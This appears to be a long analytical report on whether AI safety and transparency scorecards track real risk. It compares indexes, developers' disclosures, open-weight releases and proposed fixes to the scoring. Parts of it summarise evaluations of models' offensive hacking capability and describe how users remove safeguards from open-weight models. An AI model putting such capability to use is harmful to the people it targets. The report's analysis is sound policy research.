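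The study of the White House commitments is a better test because it includes IBM. Its evidence ends in December 2024, so the table gives Transparency Index scores from both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Transparency Index 2024 | Transparency Index 2025 | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 53.3% |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 66.7% |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 83.3% |
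| Google | 47 | 41 | 76.7% |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 66.7% |

IBM falls from first of the six to last, whichever edition of the Transparency Index is used. Meta also drops relative to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google if its 2024 score is used, but in the 2025 edition it was already behind them. Differences in method can't explain much of this, because Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring method on the Index, though they used it to assess different things.

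IBM did well where the two schemes overlap, satisfying six of the seven indicators on public reporting, one more than OpenAI. It got no points for red-teaming, protecting weights or rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and these account for 8 of its 14 missing points. These scores may be out of date, since in 2025 Wan and colleagues gave IBM nearly all the Transparency Index's points on risks, safeguards and monitoring. Some of IBM's fall could simply reflect what it had published by the end of 2024.

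Nobody has tested whether research groups would fall in the ranking in the same way. The Allen Institute for AI would probably get low grades for its risk assessment and safety framework, judging by how little the Olmo 3 paper contains about hazards. But Olmo 3 is far less capable than GPT-6 Astra and may pose little catastrophic risk, so a low grade for managing that risk would be hard to interpret.

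### Policies on paper

These scorecards also depend heavily on documents. Wang and colleagues used only documents, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety practice.

By a rough count, 7 of the institute's 37 indicators depend mainly on evidence from outside the company: four sets of safety benchmarks, safety incidents, military use and the treatment of whistleblowers. Most of the others require the company to have published something or answered the survey.

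Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and they also have the five highest scores. For the first time since the first edition, xAI didn't answer, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering is one of the indicators, and the answers give reviewers more to credit. Careful companies may also be more willing to take part, so the survey may not explain the whole gap. The same uncertainty applies to the self-written reports in the Transparency Index.

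The governance grades show how a written policy can help a company with a poor record. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing other dissent. Meta got a D+, while DeepSeek and Mistral, which had no published policy and no reported cases of retaliation, each got an F. The lack of reports doesn't prove that their staff can speak freely, but it isn't evidence that they are treated worse than Meta's staff.

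A company with lawyers and policy staff can produce a whistleblowing policy and a safety framework much more easily than a university laboratory. But documents alone don't guarantee a good grade. xAI has published a safety framework and still failed overall, partly because the reviewers found no procedure linking its risk thresholds to decisions about releasing a model.

Relying on published policies may also put Chinese developers at a disadvantage. The institute says that American companies tend to make voluntary commitments, while Chinese companies respond more to laws and government standards, including drafts. It gave the reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules for each domain to make the comparison fairer. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's low grades may therefore reflect where the companies are based as much as their open weights.

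### Open weights as a safety problem

One indicator in the AI Safety Index, whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning, counts directly against open release. According to the grading sheets, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral released their flagship weights with no protection against this. The institute reasons that anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards and produce a harmful version. A company that offers fine-tuning only on its own platform can keep its filters running.

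Another indicator, user privacy, counts in favour of open release because reviewers consider whether people can run a company's most powerful model on their own computers, where the developer never sees what they type. Both indicators belong to the current harms domain, and the reviewers chose how much weight to give each.

Mistral objected to being ranked last. In a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it said the approach penalizes open-source efforts, because businesses that use its models can build in the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that independent scrutiny of open models is the check on that risk.

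The penalty for open weights can't explain most of Mistral's result. Mistral got an F for current harms, where Anthropic's B− was the best grade. A B− is worth 2.7 points and each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so matching Anthropic would have added at most

2.7 / 6 = 0.45

to Mistral's score. That would have raised it from 0.33 to 0.78, still below Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. Mistral also failed four other domains, in which it could have earned credit by publishing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy without closing its models.

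Mistral did badly on tests of behaviour too. On AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that it should refuse, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.40. Z.ai, which also releases the weights of its flagship model, scored 0.94 with GLM 5.1, slightly higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 0.93. Z.ai's result shows that a developer of open models can train its model to refuse harmful requests. Mistral has a fair objection that these tests leave out the controls its customers add, though some customers won't add any.

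Mistral has a stronger case on outside scrutiny. The index has an indicator for whether a company lets independent experts test a model before release, but none for the tests that anyone can run on downloaded weights afterwards. Researchers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's permission, which makes it harder for the company to hide a bad result. However, a developer that finds a serious problem before release can still withhold the model, while it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

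The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that graded companies' safety policies in 2023, gave a similar reason for treating open release as a drawback. It acknowledged that open developers can try to enforce their licences, but argued that a company with an API has more ways to deal with misuse, including updating or withdrawing the model.

This is a good argument that a closed developer can control its model, but not that it will. xAI kept its flagship model's weights closed, yet its Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour on X during one 24-hour period, according to reporting cited by the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers gave xAI an F for current harms. A scorer who gives points for control over a model should therefore check whether the company uses that control.

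Wang and colleagues had a more specific disagreement with Meta about what counts as sharing information. Meta said it had met its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers counted that as public reporting and gave points for information sharing only when a company told governments or other companies something it had not told the public. Meta still satisfied three of the four indicators on sharing, so the rule had little effect on its score. But under this rule a developer can't satisfy those indicators by publishing everything it knows.

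The commitment to protect weights also fits open developers poorly. It covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, and Meta and the image-model company Stability AI both scored zero on it. A company that plans to release a model has less to lose from theft, although a thief could still use the model before the company finishes its safety tests. Wang and colleagues defend the low marks by arguing that at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

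Dropping these three indicators would raise Meta from 66.7% to 74.1% (20 out of 27) and move it ahead of Amazon. IBM would rise to 59.3% but still come last of the six companies in the table above, so its fall doesn't depend on how the scorers treated weights.

Another objection concerns the graders. Axios notes that the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed or whether one harsh grader changed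 a company's rank.

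## Do high-scoring models pose less risk, or more?

Documentation-based scores don't rise or fall consistently with risk. Among eight well-known developers in the 2025 Transparency Index, those with higher scores tended to have more capable models, which could do more harm if misused. The highest-ranked models on openness indexes are research models that are probably too weak to cause the most severe harm. The clearest cases of a higher scorer posing more risk involve powerful open-weight models, which outrank weaker closed models for openness and which their developers can't recall.

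### Inversion and secrecy

Critics who call these scores misleading about risk may mean that higher-scoring models pose more risk, or that developers disclose least where the stakes are highest.

These charges imply opposite rankings. If inversion were the rule, a high score would usually indicate a more dangerous model. If developers were instead most secretive about their most dangerous models, those models would score lowest, and a buyer who picked the highest scorer would usually get a safer model. The public would still be badly served, because it would know least about the most dangerous models.

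Olmo 3 scores 89 on Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, while OpenAI's o3 scores 6. Olmo 3 is also far less capable than today's frontier systems, so in its case a high score goes with low risk.

The agreement between scores and risk may have little to do with disclosure. Capable models can do more harm, and they also cost so much to build that companies guard their methods. Capability could therefore explain both the higher risk and the lower scores. If the Allen Institute for AI took Olmo 3's training data offline, its score would drop but the model would be no more dangerous. OpenAI could publish the data behind GPT-6 Astra without making the model any less useful to a hacker. If capability is the only reason scores match risk, they will stop matching when somebody releases a very capable model openly.

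### Four parts of risk

How much harm a model could do depends on at least four things:

- capability, or what the model can do for someone who wants to cause harm
- reach, or how many people use it and for what
- safeguards, or how often they stop a harmful request
- withdrawal, or whether the developer can change or remove the model after release

The first three roughly multiply:

successful misuses per month = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × share of those that succeed

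Withdrawal determines how many months the misuse can continue. The invented numbers below show how a weaker, less popular model can do more harm than a stronger one.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per month | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share that get past the safeguards | 5% | 100% |
| Share of those that succeed | 10% | 4% |
| Successful misuses per month | 5 | 8 |
| Time until the developer stops them | 2 months | Never |
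| Successful misuses in the first year | 10 | 96 |

If the closed model's safeguards missed half of the attempts instead of 5%, the model would allow 50 successful misuses a month and overtake the open-weight model's yearly total within two months. Keeping the weights closed makes a model safer only if the company has working safeguards and reacts quickly.

Three real models differ on these points. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model that Moonshot AI launched in October 2026.

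| | Olmo 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Fully open research model | Near-frontier open-weight model | Closed frontier system |
| Capability | Far below the frontier | Close to the frontier | At the frontier |
| Reach | Anyone can download it | Anyone can download it; Moonshot also runs an app and API | Anthropic's customers; vetted users for Mythos |
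| Safeguards | Users can remove them | Users can remove them, but Moonshot also filtered the training data | Anthropic controls them, and relaxes some for vetted users |
| Withdrawal | Not possible | Not possible | Possible |

Olmo 3 looks bad on safeguards and withdrawal, but its limited capability makes the most severe harms unlikely. That limit doesn't do much to prevent harms that need little capability, such as spam or abusive messages.

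Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same problems with safeguards and withdrawal, and it is much more capable. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model solved 65.7% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents. GPT-6 Astra solved 58.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.4%.

Anthropic's models are probably the most dangerous of the three if someone gets past the safeguards. But Anthropic can watch for misuse, tighten its filters and cut off a customer. Moonshot can't do any of these for copies of its models on other people's computers.

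A published usage policy is a much weaker safeguard for open-weight models. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0. In their reading, these licences grant rights so broad that they leave no legal room to forbid particular uses. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models but releases most of them under Apache 2.0, so it might lose if it tried to enforce the policy in court. It would also have trouble finding out who had broken it. A scorer who gives one point for a list of prohibited uses gives Alibaba the same credit as a company that can suspend accounts. All 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index earned that point.

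### A case of inversion

Openness indexes do rank some riskier models above less risky ones. Artificial Analysis gives any model with public weights at least 3 of 18 points, or 17 out of 100, however little else its developer discloses. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has public weights, so it must rank above OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5 nano, which scores 6.

Kimi K2.6 is also much more capable than GPT-5 nano. The research organization Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6 and GPT-5 nano scores 141.0. The uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Kimi K2.6 poses more risk on capability, safeguards and withdrawal. GPT-5 nano could plausibly be the more dangerous model only because of its reach, since OpenAI may have more customers for it.

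### How far open-weight models trail

Cases like this will become more serious if open-weight models get closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that they trailed the best closed models by four months on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the most capable open-weight model and found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better.

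The estimate depends on what "clearly better" means. Epoch AI's researchers resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient, and the lag grows to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher estimated score. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

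Other estimates of how far open models trail the frontier vary. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the overall capability of DeepSeek V4, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones.

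| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| AISI | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | Overall capability of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

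Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests, which would explain the longer lag on private tests. Epoch AI acknowledges this and adds that closed developers don't always release their best models, so the true lag is probably longer than four months.

The sources also disagree on whether the gap is growing. By Epoch AI's measure, it has grown slightly from the previous estimate of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. AISI found that the gap in hacking has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it had been through most of 2025.

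Even the longest of these lags leaves defenders little time to prepare. AISI describes the gap as time for them to act before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. If the lag is four to ten months, an ability that only closed models have in December 2026 could be in a downloadable model between April and October 2027. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps made by two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

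### Hazard tests of open-weight models

Outside tests of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, show the gap more concretely. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model attacked a simulated company network in 32 steps, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers also gave it 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and counted how often it could exploit one to run arbitrary code, the most severe outcome.

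| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |
| Browser flaws fully exploited | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 was well behind the closed models but ahead of GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 on average and had been the most capable open-weight model for hacking a month earlier. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

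The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, but customers get versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so its results are much closer to what an ordinary user could get. The table therefore shows a gap in capability, and the gap in actual risk could be smaller or even reversed.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached a similar conclusion with a different test. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on that test. Closed frontier models solved their first tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

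Price also affects reach. AISI estimated that one long run of its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. V4-Pro got less far on average, but many cheap attempts can partly make up for a lower success rate.

### The added risk of releasing weights

A dangerous ability in an open-weight model matters less if people can already get it elsewhere. Researchers therefore often ask about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as how far a release increases risk to society beyond that from existing models and other technologies:

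marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

OpenAI used this approach before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Because OpenAI could do little about the model after release, it gave more weight than usual to the comparison with existing technology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The comparison also included a version of o3 without the usual refusals, to estimate what a determined attacker could already get from a closed model.

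*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on one test of practical biology knowledge. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models did about as well, so by this test gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. But the best models also scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. A release can have a low marginal risk because earlier releases have already made a dangerous ability common.

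Small additions also accumulate. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the total risk by 5%, which looks minor next to the models already available. After ten releases the total has grown by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.63, or 63%,

although no single developer added more than a small amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point without numbers.

A comparison on release day can also miss changes that users later make to the model. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites analyses showing that people have modified many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model's safeguards are easy to bypass, as with DeepSeek-R1.

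Releasing weights also has benefits, which should be weighed against the risks. AISI notes that people can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it, without worrying that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research needs access to the weights. Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organizations find and fix weaknesses in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Such fixes would lower the marginal risk of releasing a model, and could make it negative for a weak one.

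Nobody has measured the net effect well. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites 2024 work by Kapoor and colleagues in calling it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. More than two years after that work, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Chae and colleagues raise a concern about misuse by non-state groups, citing the main US government report on the subject, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in 2024. That concern is reasonable, but a list of possible misuses doesn't show how many a new release would add.

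### Moonshot's filtered model

Moonshot applied a marginal-risk test to its own model. In AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and reinforcement learning exercises, but kept general programming skills. It then compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts.

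| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have beaten Kimi K3 by 57.2 points. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. Whether this was enough depends on the baseline. The released version scores no higher on this test than DeepSeek's open-weight model, while the unfiltered version would have set a new high. But the released version still scores far higher than Moonshot's own previous model.

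Filtering training data has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because users can't recover knowledge the model never learned by removing a safeguard. *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites evidence that filtering prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly, though it describes the available techniques overall as immature. A model with strong general programming skills may still work out much of what the filter removed, which would explain why the score stayed at 81%.

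A rubric score might not reflect any of this. If Moonshot had released the unfiltered version with the same amount of documentation, a scorer would have given it the same grade. As with other filters, outsiders can't check how well this one worked without details of the training data, which Moonshot did not disclose for Kimi K3.

### Transparency and capability among eight developers

For a broader test, the table compares 2025 Transparency Index scores with Epoch AI's capability scores for the same eight developers as the earlier comparison with safety grades. Where a family has several models, the table uses Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), the first large Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

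| Developer | Transparency score (rank) | Capability score (rank) | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (1) | 143.4 (3) | −2 |
| Google | 41 (2) | 146.7 (2) | 0 |
| OpenAI | 35 (3) | 147.3 (1) | +2 |
| DeepSeek | 32 (4) | 139.9 (4) | 0 |
| Meta | 31 (5) | 133.1 (8) | −3 |
| Alibaba | 26 (6) | 139.7 (5) | +1 |
| Mistral | 18 (7) | 135.4 (7) | 0 |
| xAI | 14 (8) | 139.2 (6) | +2 |

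The squared differences add up to 22, so Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones, is

ρ = 1 − (6 × 22) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.74.

The more transparent of these developers tended to have more capable models. In 21 of the 28 pairs, the company with the higher transparency score also had the higher capability score. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation this strong in either direction would occur about one time in 20. But some of the ranks are uncertain, because the capability scores of DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI are less than a point apart.

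This result would be good evidence of inversion if capability were the same as risk, but it depends on which companies are in the table. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs had the three highest transparency scores and are missing. If their models were less capable than those of the eight companies in the table, which is likely at least for IBM's small Granite model, the correlation among all eleven would be between −0.30 and −0.34, depending on the order of those three. Instead of inversion, that would show a weak tendency for the most transparent developers to have the least capable models.

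Capability is also an imperfect proxy for risk. Epoch AI's index measures general ability, and a model that is good at ordinary work may not be equally good at causing harm. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on the coding test, but Moonshot says Kimi is still behind the best closed models at hacking.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had the three most capable models in the table, and they also have the best safety grades. Their models could do more harm if misused, but the companies do more to prevent that harm. The correlation can't show which effect is larger. It also doesn't account for how many people each model reaches, or for the difference between Llama 4, which anyone can download, and Gemini 2.5, which Google can change quickly.

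### Training compute and secrecy

There is better evidence for the claim that developers are most secretive about their most powerful models, at least when it comes to the computing power used in training. Wan and colleagues remark that developers disclose the least about training compute for the models thought to have used the most. They rely on Epoch AI's estimates, some of which also appear in Epoch AI's capability data.

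| Model | Estimated training operations | Transparency points for computing power (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Qwen 3 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No estimate | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | No estimate | 0 |
| o3 | No estimate | 0 |

By these estimates, Grok 3 took about 100 times as much computing power as DeepSeek-R1, and xAI disclosed less about it. IBM and Writer, which build much smaller models, earned all nine points. But this pattern is partly a guess, because Epoch AI's data include no figure for Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3. That makes it hardest to check for the developers that disclose the least.

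The pattern is different for hazards. Of the 10 points for risks and safeguards in the model, Anthropic and OpenAI each earned 7, Google 3, Meta 1 and Alibaba none. xAI, whose Grok 3 has the largest estimate in the table, also earned none, making it the clearest example of a developer that is secretive about both.

The largest companies also disclose little about their models' reach, which is part of the risk. Twelve indicators in the Index cover how much people use a model, who those people are and which products depend on it. Writer earned 11 of the 12 points, Anthropic 5, and Google and OpenAI 2 each. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. Someone trying to estimate a model's risk from public documents may therefore learn what the model can do and how the developer restricts it, but not how many people could be affected.

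### Reporting bias

A developer that tests for hazards and publishes the results can look more dangerous than one that never checks. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes a warning about weapons, while DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V4 has no section on hazards, so readers comparing the two would find an alarming result only in Anthropic's. AISI's tests later showed that V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on shorter hacking tasks, and that V4-Pro's safeguards posed little obstacle.

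Companies have a financial reason not to publish their models' risks. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on ability tests help sell a model, while disclosing a hazard could increase a company's liability and invite lawsuits. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published results on what their models could do. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI had tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

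The chance that a reader sees an alarming result is

P(seen) = P(dangerous) × P(tested) × P(published)

where "tested" means that the developer ran a test good enough to reveal the danger. Consider two invented developers. The careful one has a 30% chance of building a dangerous model, a 90% chance of testing it properly and a 90% chance of publishing what it finds. The careless one has a 50% chance of building a dangerous model, but only a 20% chance of testing it and a 20% chance of publishing.

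Careful developer: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.24

Careless developer: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02

The careful developer is about 12 times as likely to make alarming news, although its models are safer on average. Now suppose that neither has published an alarming result. The chance that the careful developer's model is dangerous after all is

(0.3 × 0.19) / (1 − 0.243) ≈ 0.08,

where 0.19 is the chance that a danger stays hidden. For the careless developer it is

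(0.5 × 0.96) / (1 − 0.02) ≈ 0.49,

almost the same as before. A lack of bad news is reassuring only if the developer would probably have found and published it.

Documentation-based scoring partly corrects this bias, because a company earns the point for publishing a hazard test whatever the result. It can't correct for the choice of tests, and a company may publish the ones that make it look careful. Of the 13 companies, only IBM released enough information for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

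Outside testers don't share the developer's incentives, but they test only some models. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because they were likely to be the best open-weight models at hacking. This is a sensible use of limited time, but as a result alarming findings accumulate for prominent models while obscure ones go unexamined. The best reason to expect little severe harm from Olmo 3 is its limited capability, since its developers' headline results include no hazard tests.

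## How could a score be made to track risk?

A documentation-based score would track risk more closely if scorers set stricter requirements for more capable models and outsiders checked developers' claims. Other proposed changes, such as splitting the total into separate scores, make a score fairer or easier to interpret but add no information about how dangerous a model is. In late 2026, outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Small open projects have no such evaluators, although anyone can test their models.

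### Separate scores instead of one total

When a scorer adds up points, a developer can make up for saying nothing about hazards by disclosing more about its data. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indexes that rank countries, warns that a combined score may hide serious failings on one topic.

A scorer who wants to keep a single number can make this kind of offsetting harder by using a geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. A score near zero on either topic then pulls the result down sharply. The table applies both kinds of mean to DeepSeek's and OpenAI's topic averages in the 2025 Transparency Index.

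| Developer | How it built the model | Safety | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 39% | 13% | 26% | 23% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 70% | 36% | 12% |

OpenAI leads on the ordinary mean, but DeepSeek leads on the geometric mean because OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it built o3. Someone worried about misuse would learn more from the safety column than from either mean.

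Separate scores would be little extra work for the Transparency Index team, since Wan and colleagues already sort their indicators into 18 topics. The main drawback would be less publicity. The handbook quotes supporters of combining scores, who argue that a single figure attracts the media and therefore policymakers. Journalists might also add up the separate scores themselves. A high safety score would still mean only that the developer had published a lot about safety.

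### Counting only the items that apply

Suppose a research project discloses 53 of 100 items, and 12 of the 47 it misses don't apply to it, perhaps because it has no customers. Leaving those 12 out gives

53 / (100 − 12) = 53/88 ≈ 60%.

Dropping inapplicable items is fairer to the project, but it gives every developer a reason to declare items inapplicable, since persuading a scorer to drop them raises the score without revealing anything. The project could also have reached 60% by publishing seven more items instead of having 12 dropped, but publishing takes work and may reveal something valuable.

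High scorers gain the most from each exemption. Dropping one missed item out of 100 raises a score of 53% by about half a point (53/99 − 53/100), but raises a score of 90% by about 0.9 points, almost as much as the one point gained by disclosing the item.

Scorers can limit the abuse by deciding for themselves which items apply, using facts that anyone can check, such as whether the developer runs an API. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) took this approach when grading three companies' reports on chemical and biological tests. The researchers judged that 20 of their criteria applied to one test in OpenAI's o3 report, which met 11 of them at least partly. For another test, 22 applied and the report met 8. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment, so developers could object but did not decide which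 criteria applied.

A scorer can also replace an item instead of dropping it. Reed and colleagues' criteria call for human experts' results on the same test. If there was no human comparison, the report has to explain why and offer another comparison. Similarly, a scorer could excuse an open-weight developer from describing how it suspends accounts, and instead ask what it tested before a release it can't reverse.

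Replacing an item that doesn't apply to a model, instead of dropping it, matters more for risk than for fairness. If a downloadable model is capable, part of the danger is that its makers can't monitor everyone who uses it. Marking them down for not reporting on monitoring seems unfair, but dropping the item would raise a powerful open-weight model's score because of something that makes it riskier.

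### Showing how the ranks depend on the weights

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produced them. Equal weights are a judgement too. The handbook recommends recalculating the index with different weights, with different ways of combining scores, and with some indicators left out, then reporting a range of plausible ranks.

The AI Transparency Atlas shows what such a range would look like. Among Llama 4, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 comes first under both the published weights and equal section weights, while the other two swap places. A scorer could report Llama 4 as first and each of the others as "second to third". The calculation takes little time once the item scores exist, but it can't show which weights best reflect risk or correct a wrong item score.

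Item scores may be the bigger problem, judging by ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. These ratings resemble documentation-based scores because agencies rely heavily on what companies report, and companies have broad discretion over what to include, though agencies also use other evidence, such as court cases.

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each agency combined them, and divided the disagreement into three parts.

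| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying and another doesn't | 38% |
| Weights | Both consider lobbying, but one counts it for more | 6% |

If the same is true of AI rubrics, publishing alternative weights would address the smallest source of disagreement. Grok 3 fits this pattern, since weights don't explain the gap between its Atlas and Transparency Index scores. Weights can still determine which of two developers with similar totals ranks higher, as they do for DeepSeek and OpenAI.

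Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a firm that an agency rated highly in one category tended to get high ratings from that agency in other categories. The effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for which firm and category the agency was rating. AI scorers could similarly be too generous to a company they already consider careful. Having different people grade different topics would help.

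It is harder to establish whether ratings like these predict how companies behave. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that ESG scores contain a signal despite the disagreement, especially about stock returns. But a firm's shares can do well while it pollutes, so this is weak support for using the scores to predict environmental or social harm. Credit ratings can be checked against a clear outcome, whether the borrower defaults. AI scorers have no comparable record of how much harm each model has caused, so it is difficult to tell whether any fix to the scores has worked.

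The 2023 article also opposes standardizing ESG ratings, arguing that this would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for firms to manipulate. That is a good reason to keep using several AI rubrics, even though their disagreements are confusing.

### Asking more of capable models

A scorer could require more items as models become more capable, much as the EU's AI Act adds duties for models with systemic risk. Suppose every developer has to meet 40 basic items, and developers of the most capable models have to meet another 20 on hazard tests, safeguards and outside evaluation. A developer that meets 32 of the basic items and 4 of the others has met 80% of the basic list but 60% of the full list.

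Less capable model: 32/40 = 80%

Highly capable model: (32 + 4)/60 = 60%

A score could track risk by rating the same documents lower when the model could do more harm. A small research model would no longer lose points for lacking an expensive bioweapons study, and a near-frontier model like Kimi K3.1 Pro could not earn a high score just by describing its architecture well.

This repair connects the score to risk better than the others do, but only if the scorer publishes the model's tier next to the score. A frontier system that meets all 60 of its items may still be far more dangerous than a small model that meets 20 of its 40. Readers need the tier to judge roughly how much harm a model could do, because the score measures how much outsiders know about it.

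Someone also has to decide where the tiers begin. Training compute is a poor basis, because several frontier developers don't disclose it and outside estimates are too rough for borderline models such as DeepSeek-V4. Outside tests of capability don't depend on the developer's documents, but they take time and may miss abilities that matter for misuse. Putting a borderline model in the wrong tier could change its developer's score by 20 points, as in the example.

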